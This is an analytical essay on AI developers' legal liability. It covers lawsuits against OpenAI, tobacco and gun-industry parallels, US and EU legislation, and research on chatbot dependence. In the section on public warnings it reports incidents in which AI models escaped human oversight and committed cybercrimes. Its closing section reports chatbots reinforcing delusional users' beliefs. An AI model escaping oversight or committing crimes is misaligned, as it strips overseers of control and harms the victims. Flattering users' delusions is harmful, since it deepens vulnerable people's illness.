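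A gunman killed two people at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. One victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. She has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

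OpenAI's argument is stronger here than in the Raine case. The gunman chose to kill, and courts are reluctant to hold a company liable for a stranger's crime unless it had reason to expect it. The outcome should depend heavily on what he wrote to the chatbot. If he asked only general questions about guns and campus life, OpenAI had little to act on, but if the conversations made his intention plain, it had information that nobody else did. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) argues that AI companies can no longer credibly plead that they could not have known. This is too sweeping, because a company can know that some users are dangerous without knowing which ones.

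A stalking case shows that a company can block a user once it has identified him. A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, saying her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before she sued, when it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer says the company had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over his chat logs. The order was an emergency measure and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

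### The states sue

State governments can bring cases in which an individual user's conduct matters much less. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable for what the state calls "reckless and willful conduct". On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits.

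Bernard and Hendrix (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026) report that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite assurances to parents, easily bypassed guardrails, and the company's description of its app as suitable for users aged 12 or 13 and over. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and designed its models to build dependence.

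In a case about deception, a court asks what the company told the public and whether it was true, so a teenager's breach of the terms does not rebut a claim that the company misled the teenager's parents. The terms may even hurt OpenAI's case. The states allege that it promoted ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", while it told users in its contract that they relied on the answers at their own risk. The company can reply that a product can be generally reliable and still make mistakes, so the states will need to identify specific claims that were false.

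States used a similar advantage against cigarette makers in the 1990s. They sued to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers, and argued that the companies could not blame the taxpayer for choosing to smoke. In 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years.

### The social media trials

Social media companies have already put a version of the AI companies' defence to a jury. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a 20-year-old woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. Meta had argued that her difficult home life, not its app, caused her troubles. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, leaving none for her or her family. Both companies said they would appeal.

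She won even though she could not use strict product liability. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had rejected that theory for social media platforms in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Defendants' Demurrer to Master Complaint and Three Short Form Complaints* (2023), but allowed negligence claims to continue. OpenAI could therefore still be liable even if a court ruled that ChatGPT is a service. Judges have also disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. National Law Review contrasts a California ruling that Facebook is more like a service with a federal case in which the court considered whether each disputed feature was a product.

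Also in March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August, and Bernard and Hendrix think the settlement may have encouraged the October suits against OpenAI. Many of the claims are the same, including manipulation of users and misuse of children's data.

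These cases link the tobacco litigation to the AI suits because lawyers have reused the same targets and methods. The lawyers attack the product's design, look for internal warnings that executives ignored, and accuse the company of reassuring the public. The Social Media Victims Law Center, founded in 2021 to sue social media companies, represents many of the families in the ChatGPT cases.

The approach does not always work, and a jury's sympathy for one injured user does not give every affected institution a right to sue. A California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

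### How closely the defence resembles tobacco's

Much of OpenAI's answer in Raine is ordinary pleading. Defendants in California list every possible defence at the start because they may lose the ones they leave out. A ladder manufacturer sued over a death would also deny causing it, plead misuse and comparative fault, and cite the instructions. Cigarette companies also pleaded alternative defences, but their conduct was dishonest because they spent years publicly denying a danger they knew about.

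OpenAI's attention to Adam's life is closer to tobacco practice. The company has stressed his earlier suicidal thoughts and the people who, he said, ignored him, much as cigarette companies' lawyers dwelt on the smoker's history. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's lawyers had also asked the family for a list of people who attended his memorial service and any videos and eulogies. Those who attended might be witnesses, and a court cannot judge what caused a suicide without asking about the person's state of mind. But being vulnerable does not put a person at fault, and a defendant who injures an unusually fragile person generally has to pay for the full injury. A product with hundreds of millions of users will certainly reach some who are suicidal.

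The resemblance is closest where OpenAI treats conversations it designed ChatGPT to handle as misuse. It is inconsistent to train the chatbot to support people in distress and then treat a distressed teenager's part in those conversations as a breach of contract. Tobacco companies did something similar when they sold filter cigarettes to worried smokers and later blamed them for continuing to smoke. OpenAI may reply that its rule prohibits seeking help to commit suicide, not seeking support. That distinction is reasonable in a policy, but a person in crisis may move from one to the other within a few messages, and only OpenAI can program the chatbot to respond when that happens.

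The misuse argument does poorly on the deflection test as a defence to the Raines' claim. A suicidal 16-year-old had little ability to protect himself by following the terms, while OpenAI could have changed the model's instructions or alerted somebody. OpenAI is also using the terms to resist liability. The argument does better on whether the message replaced a design change, because OpenAI had safeguards and says they worked many times. A trial would have to decide whether those safeguards were good enough.

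No court has yet made findings about OpenAI like those against the cigarette companies in 2006, and the families' account of its motives remains unproven. But the families have ChatGPT transcripts, a kind of evidence that smokers lacked. Lawyers in the Cipollone case had to use advertisements and relatives' memories to reconstruct what Rose Cipollone had known and believed over forty years. The transcripts record what the user wrote, what ChatGPT replied and when, so jurors can check whether the user bypassed the safeguards or they failed on their own.

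## Lobbying over who is liable: the developer or the user

AI companies are lobbying legislators over whether a developer should be liable, along with the user, when someone uses its model to do harm. There is a respectable argument for holding only the user liable, and some of its best advocates don't sell AI products.

### "Regulate the use, not the model"

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's deep learning group, compared AI to an electric motor in 2024. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and each needs different rules. He argued that if the motor's manufacturer had to pay for every harmful use, it would stop making motors or make them too weak to be useful. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, had asked US senators in May 2023 to regulate specific uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Arthur Mensch, who runs the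 French developer Mistral, pointed out that nobody regulates the programming language C, even though criminals write malware in it.

Whether a request is dangerous often depends on facts the model doesn't have. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a phishing email, which may be an ordinary business message until somebody adds a malicious link. Fraud is also a crime whatever tool is used, so the law already covers the person who commits it. Rules about uses can be stricter for hospitals than for poets. A developer liable for everything people did with its model would have a reason to refuse useful requests, or to stop releasing open-weight models, whose use it cannot supervise.

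The main reply is that many harms begin before anyone uses the model. *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, a Just Security essay on American AI policy, argues that they "originate in choices made during development", and that state law has long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. This is compatible with Ng's example, since the maker of a motor that overheats and starts fires can't blame the blender company. His argument protects the maker of a motor that works properly, but a model that gives wrong doses isn't working properly.

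Suppose 1,000 employers use hiring tools built on one model, which marks down applicants over 50. Each employer could detect the bias with a $20,000 audit, at a total cost of $20 million. The developer could find and correct it once for $500,000. Employers would still need to check for bias from their own job descriptions, which the developer never sees. But a law that regulated only the use of the model would put the whole duty on employers, who can't retrain it.

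Just Security also accuses the industry of making inconsistent arguments to legislators and courts. It says companies first tell legislators that AI needs no special rules because the general law on negligence and defective products already covers it. When injured people sue under that law, developers reply that a chatbot is a service, not a product, or that they owed the user no duty of care. The essay does not show that the same company made both arguments. Still, a legislator who is told that general law is sufficient has good reason to ask whether the company will say the same in court.

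### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, put the strictest duties on systems intended for high-risk purposes such as hiring. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so in 2022 the member states discussed whether its developer should carry these duties. Google and Microsoft argued that the duties belonged to the companies that chose to apply a model to a high-risk use. OpenAI made a similar case to European officials that September, in a paper that Time magazine revealed the following year. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, but it accepted that people could use the model in high-risk ways.

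In April 2023, more than 50 researchers and organizations objected in a brief from the AI Now Institute, an American research group. They warned that large developers could use a standard legal disclaimer to shift responsibility to smaller companies that had neither the access nor the resources to fix the model.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a separate, lighter set of duties for developers of foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct, arguing that the risk lay in the applications. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both companies had lobbied against the duties.

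Negotiators reached a compromise in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and inform the companies that build on it, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The high-risk duties still fall mainly on the company that supplies a system for a high-risk purpose. The large developers had therefore kept their models out of the high-risk category, although the law did regulate them. It is unclear how much of this the lobbying achieved, because several governments wanted to protect domestic developers anyway.

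### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Californian state senator, proposed SB 1047, a bill to hold AI developers responsible for catastrophes. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state's Attorney General could have sued developers that failed to meet these requirements.

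OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Ng also opposed it, saying it regulated a general-purpose technology instead of its applications. Open-weight developers worried that they could be liable after a stranger had removed their safeguards. Wiener replied that developers could already be sued for carelessness under ordinary law. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener made many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

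The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He made the argument about uses, objecting that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He also objected that the bill covered too little, because smaller models could be just as dangerous.

Several states afterwards shifted their bills from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute. Newsom signed one of these bills, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

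### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to override many state AI laws. Its proposals, published as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The framework has no legal force unless Congress acts on it.

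The framework would still have let states enforce general laws against developers, including laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. It also called on Congress to require AI services that minors are likely to use to reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation, although it warned against "open-ended liability" in the same list.

The clause's effect depends on what "penalize" means. If it covers only fines and other punishments by the state, injured people could still sue for damages. Just Security reads the clause more broadly, as a bar on holding developers responsible when, for example, someone uses their model for fraud. On that reading, the clause could defeat the suit by the widow of the Florida State University shooting victim, because the gunman's conduct was unlawful. It would not obviously affect the Raine family's suit, since suicide is not a crime in California.

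Not all Republicans agreed with the White House. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a draft bill that, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), differed from the framework on developers' liability and would have repealed Section 230. In July, two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, reports that the original version would have overridden new state rules on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure, but generally left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. A revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws.

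### The law that protects gun makers

In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars suits against American gun makers and sellers over the "criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun. The barred suits include claims for damages, fines and court orders, according to the definition quoted by Everytown Law, which litigates for gun control. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2022), courts also had to dismiss suits that were already under way.

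The case for the law is much like the case for regulating AI's uses. *Victories & Challenges As The Protection Of Lawful Commerce In Arms Act*, an article in the National Rifle Association magazine America's 1st Freedom, argues that when a criminal misuses a gun, a car or a baseball bat, the criminal is liable and the manufacturer is not. It also quotes a lawyer who said in 2000 that legal fees alone could bankrupt the industry. This is a serious argument for some kind of protection, because defending lawsuits can put a company out of business even if it never loses one. But the article overstates the traditional rule, because courts have sometimes held a business liable for someone else's crime that it should have foreseen and guarded against.

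The immunity has exceptions. The best known, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act*, applies to companies that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used it to challenge Remington's advertising, and Remington's insurers agreed to pay $73 million in 2022. The U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act*, a discussion draft from June 2026, would widen the immunity and again require courts to dismiss pending suits.

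Like the gun law, the White House clause protects the maker from liability for a third party's crime. It is narrower because it restricts only the states and preserves their general laws, but it has no exception for a developer that broke the law itself. A developer that runs a model on its own servers also receives each request and can refuse it, whereas a gun maker cannot know when someone is about to fire. This weakens the traditional reason for excusing the maker, though the developer of an open-weight model is in a position much closer to the gun maker's.

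Cigarette companies sought such a broad federal shield but never obtained it. A settlement that they and the states proposed in 1997 would have barred class actions and limited punitive damages for past conduct. It needed an act of Congress, and the bill failed in the Senate the following year.

### Illinois: SB 3444 and SB 315

Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on 4 February 2026. Under the bill, an AI developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish a safety plan and a report on each new model, and follow the plan until the model's release.

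The bill protected developers when somebody used the model to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and when the model itself, "with no meaningful human intervention", did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The argument about uses cannot justify protection in the second situation, because there may be no user at fault.

The threshold also meant that a developer could owe less for causing more harm. If its carelessness seriously injured 99 people, each with $1 million in damages, they could sue for $99 million. If it seriously injured 100 people and the developer had published its documents, they could recover nothing from it.

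A developer could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety rules for general-purpose models or by agreeing to federal testing, provided it had a similar safety plan. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) had already asked California Governor Newsom on OpenAI's behalf to let developers meet state requirements this way. The similarity does not show that OpenAI wrote the Illinois bill.

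OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444 that spring. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic opposed the bill in April. Its head of state government relations told Fortune that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since the bill left developers liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. But critics had good reason to think the bill required too little of developers in return for protection. The law professor Anat Lior points out in Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*,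 that the law on highly dangerous activities usually holds a company liable whatever its state of mind, and that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard.

A liability limit can still protect victims, as nuclear power shows. American nuclear companies pay into shared insurance pools. According to PPC Land, these pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. SB 3444 included no such pool. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, said that nuclear companies also have to follow detailed safety rules, which do not yet exist for AI.

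Cunningham himself said in April that the final bill was very unlikely to include "sweeping liability relief". In May OpenAI abandoned that provision. Niedermeyer wrote in her testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to a report reprinted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards common national standards and had said nothing about the safe harbor.

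The explanation is hard to accept because the bill contained little besides the shield, though OpenAI may well have said nothing about the shield itself. Developers had to publish information only if they wanted protection from lawsuits, so a company that did not want the protection could have ignored almost the whole bill.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a stronger bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. He warned against letting a few companies "evade accountability and push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", according to the Daily Herald.

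| | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Safety plan | Optional, but a condition of the shield | Compulsory for large developers from 2028 |
| Independent audit | None required | Every year from 2028 |
| If a developer breaks its plan | It may lose the shield | It pays up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
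| Victims' lawsuits | Only for intentional or reckless harm if the developer meets the conditions | Existing rights stay; no new right to sue |
| Outcome | Back in the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 | Law since 6 July 2026 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page records the bill's referral to committee, which usually means a bill has stalled. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits, so Illinois has gone further than both.

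The final law, SB 315, leaves out a provision in an earlier version, SB 3261, that would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Its fines are also small for large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The threat of ordinary lawsuits, which SB 3444 would have removed, could matter much more to a developer than the new penalties.

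### Proposals to make developers liable

Other legislators want to make it easier to sue developers. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights. If it became law, OpenAI could no longer defeat a claim simply by persuading a judge that ChatGPT is a service.

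Congress had not passed any of the main proposals by December 2026, but they had become stricter. In Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *The strongest AI bills yet*, the newsletter Transformer compares three:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model.
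- The revised FRONTIER Act, now sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.

All three would let the government block a dangerous model, which would put duties on developers before any user is involved. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The European Union has gone further on compensation. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A developer can also be liable for a model that another company has built into a product.

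Under the directive, a court may still reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but not merely because a third party also contributed to the damage. Companies cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract, so the maker of the dosing app could not hold an injured European customer to a cap of $100. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses from following bad advice. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

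In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law that would have made it easier for people suing an AI company over its carelessness to prove that the carelessness caused the harm. It dropped the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Public warnings and tobacco's denial

Cigarette companies denied for decades that smoking killed people, whereas leaders of AI companies have said that their technology might kill people. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Such warnings give legislators a reason to regulate models as well as users.

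Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that warnings of existential risk serve the AI industry as well as denial served tobacco. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on automated decisions. The paper contrasts tobacco companies, which called for more research into a danger that was already clear, with AI executives, who drew attention to dangers that might come later. In 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the AI Act. In Kayser-Bril's view, talk of the end of civilization made these concerns seem small and suggested that only the developers could control what they had built. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and praised American companies' voluntary rules moments later.

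The timing suggests a motive but does not prove it. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives secretly agreed on a plan, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it. The history of the AI Act also counts against the idea that the warnings were meant to prevent regulation. Three months after von der Leyen's speech, negotiators agreed on binding duties for the developers of the most powerful models, which the 2021 draft had not contained.

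A better reason to take the warnings at face value is that many people who gain nothing from the companies' success share them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They also accused AI companies of breaking the public's trust and asked for binding standards. Some of the signatories have campaigned about these risks for years, but consumer organizations have little reason to make AI companies look powerful.

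Events have also made the warnings harder to dismiss, even if they help the companies that give them. The letter cites that summer's incidents, in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how Trump administration officials played down such risks for months, then changed their tone in April when Anthropic announced the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model.

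Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes, so asking for regulation does not clearly distinguish AI companies from tobacco companies. Its rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect the lead of its Marlboro brand. The law was still a real restriction, so a company's self-interest in a rule does not make the rule bad. It matters more which rules a company supports and whether it still supports them when they are about to apply to it.

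OpenAI has both supported and opposed regulation of AI models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the company once openly advocated licences for powerful models. By the Senate hearing of May 2025, Altman was opposing compulsory vetting before release. In December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, again called for standards to ensure that people remain in control of the future.

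Anthropic's record is also mixed. Its opposition to SB 3444 is better evidence of sincerity than a warning would be, because the bill would have protected Anthropic too. But in October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that outside evaluators could certify themselves, that the government would need to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model, and that the bill would override state laws such as SB 315. Hashim thinks business interests won. He also suggests that Anthropic was protecting itself against a capricious administration, which would be a more defensible reason for involving a judge. Anthropic said its language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

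The warnings also mostly concern a different kind of harm from the one tobacco companies denied causing, the deaths of individual customers. OpenAI speaks openly about the dangers of superintelligence but denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It may be right about both, but its openness about future catastrophes is poor evidence that it is open about injuries to current users, for which it could have to pay damages.

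The new state laws reflect the same division. No single death in the San Francisco lawsuits would count as a catastrophe under SB 315, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. Legislators can deal with individual harm separately, and OpenAI has supported some of their efforts. In its letter *Senate Bill 1119* (28 August 2026), OpenAI told Newsom that it strongly supported a Californian bill to protect children who use companion chatbots. This support is more relevant to the comparison with tobacco than a warning about extinction, because OpenAI is accepting legal duties towards children that it could have tried to leave to their parents.

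## Dependence, benefit and vulnerable users: AI compared with cigarettes, drink and betting

Whether a company can fairly tell an injured customer "it was your choice" depends partly on what it sells. That reply is fairest when the customer was an adult who understood the danger and could have stopped. It also matters how many other people use the product safely and what they gain from it, because a rule that protects the injured customer may also restrict those users.

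| Feature | Cigarettes | Alcohol | Betting | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Common among regular smokers | A recognized disorder in a minority of drinkers | A recognized disorder in a minority of players | No recognized disorder; some people report compulsive use |
| Safe level of use | None | Low risk within official guidelines | No agreed level, but many people bet without serious trouble | Unknown |
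| Benefit to ordinary users | Little beyond pleasure and relief from craving | Pleasure and sociability | Entertainment | Help with work and study, advice, company |
| Knowledge of the risk | Companies denied it for decades | People know about drunkenness, less about cancer | People know they can lose, less about the odds | People know about errors; researchers are still studying dependence |
| Minors | Most countries ban sales | Most countries ban sales | Most countries that allow betting ban it for minors | ChatGPT accepts users from 13 |

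The last column is the least certain. Researchers have studied smokers for more than seventy years, whereas ChatGPT is four years old.

### Evidence on dependence

A person can use something heavily without being addicted to it. In a psychiatric review, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, Vasiliu (2026) reserves the word "addiction" for severe cases, with signs such as loss of control, withdrawal and continued use despite harm. The two main diagnostic manuals include gambling disorder but not chatbot addiction. In *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, Montag and Becker (2026) call the question open and suggest trying the World Health Organization's criteria for gaming disorder. A user would have to lose control over their use, put the chatbot before other daily activities, carry on despite bad experiences and function worse as a result. Someone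 who uses a chatbot all day at work and copes well would not meet these criteria.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest early trials, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. None of the nine groups went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

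In a randomised trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to use it beyond the minimum, and loneliness may have made some of them use it longer. The average was only 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial is a poor guide to people who use it for hours. It does show that design affects use, because participants were randomly assigned a version of ChatGPT. Those given the expressive voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for those who typed. They did not become more dependent as a result, and for the same amount of use they were less dependent than those who typed.

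A later British trial tested the effects of a chatbot's warmth directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 adults talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Over the month, people who talked to warm versions became sadder when conversations ended. The warm versions had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

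Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, because addicts can crave a drug they no longer enjoy. In the British trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, which implies roughly 25% against 21%. Most people who showed it with a warm chatbot would therefore probably have shown it with a cold one too. The effect was larger for people who discussed emotional topics, at one extra person in 11. "Wanting" here meant sadness at the end of a conversation, which is much milder than craving a cigarette.

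*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for longer, surveying 1,182 people and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots intensively at first tended to still do so at the second survey. People who used them intensively at that point reported slightly lower wellbeing and less time with other people. Because the second survey measured use, wellbeing and social time at once, unhappy people may have withdrawn from others first and then turned to a chatbot. Many users can stop, since about a quarter of those who answered again (108 people) had stopped using Character.AI.

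Another result should make people cautious about calling chatbots addictive. In a 21-day trial reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming.

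Some surveys report high rates of dependence. Vasiliu cites one that classed 17% of Chinese adolescents as dependent on AI at first and 24% after a school term. But Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* and found that researchers often used "dependence", "addiction" and "reliance" interchangeably. A pupil who can't write an essay without AI and one who can't stop talking to it at night may therefore both count as dependent. Most of the studies also surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether AI caused the problem.

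Individual accounts show more clearly what compulsive use can look like. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries and found people addicted to role play, companionship or asking endless questions. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT and spent about two hours a day with them, taking time from his sleep and work. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace them with two sisterly characters, and he gradually improved over the next ten days.

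Such accounts cannot show how common the problem is. The evidence so far shows that some people use chatbots compulsively and that a chatbot's design can strengthen attachment, but not that chatbots cause clinical addiction or that ordinary use tends to lead to it. Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) points out that the companies hold the user data needed to identify which features encourage addiction. An AI company that cites the lack of proof in its defence should therefore be ready to share those data with researchers.

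### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the percentages of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted two of the percentages into numbers of people. By February 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than 900 million weekly users, but it gave no new percentages, so the last column assumes they stayed the same.

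| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People out of 800 million | People out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The rows cannot be added together, because some users show more than one sign. The figures are also uncertain because the conversations are so rare. Suppose 500 of a million users are psychotic or manic, and the detection system finds 400 of them but also wrongly flags 300 other people. It would report 700 people, or 0.07%, although the true share was 0.05%. More than four in ten of the people it flagged would be neither psychotic nor manic, and it would miss 100 of the 500 it was meant to find.

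These figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. People have suicidal thoughts without chatbots, and some turn to ChatGPT because they want help. But the figures weaken any claim that OpenAI could not foresee such conversations, which matters for the misuse defence in the San Francisco lawsuits.

OpenAI also published evidence of how much the developer can change. It tested its models on difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance, and its automated scoring found that the previous version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 50% of the time and the new version 97%. Clinicians compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's in the three areas and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI set the standard for these tests and chose the conversations, so the size of the improvement is open to question. Still,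 OpenAI changed the model for everyone with one update, which no user could have done.

### Altman and the "problem gambler"

About two weeks before OpenAI published these figures, Sam Altman defended relaxing ChatGPT's limits for users without mental health problems, saying the company had reduced the serious problems and had new tools. Gambling companies likewise object to restricting everyone for the sake of a few "problem gamblers", and the Reno Model raises the same concern.

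The argument is stronger for ChatGPT in one respect, because a limit on all users would inconvenience far more people for each person it might protect. OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning is about one user in 670 in a given week, whereas the Australian Productivity Commission classed about 15% of weekly gaming machine players as problem gamblers. OpenAI had also changed how its model responds to distress, while the Australian gambling industry had opposed slower machines.

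But Altman's distinction assumes that the company can tell who is vulnerable, and vulnerability can develop during use. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a clinical article, describes a minority of users who seem to drift over days or weeks into delusions or a suicidal crisis. Others lose sleep or withdraw from people before anything clearly unsafe appears in the chat. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. The company can reasonably relax the limits for people who are well, but it then has to keep watching for signs that they are no longer well.

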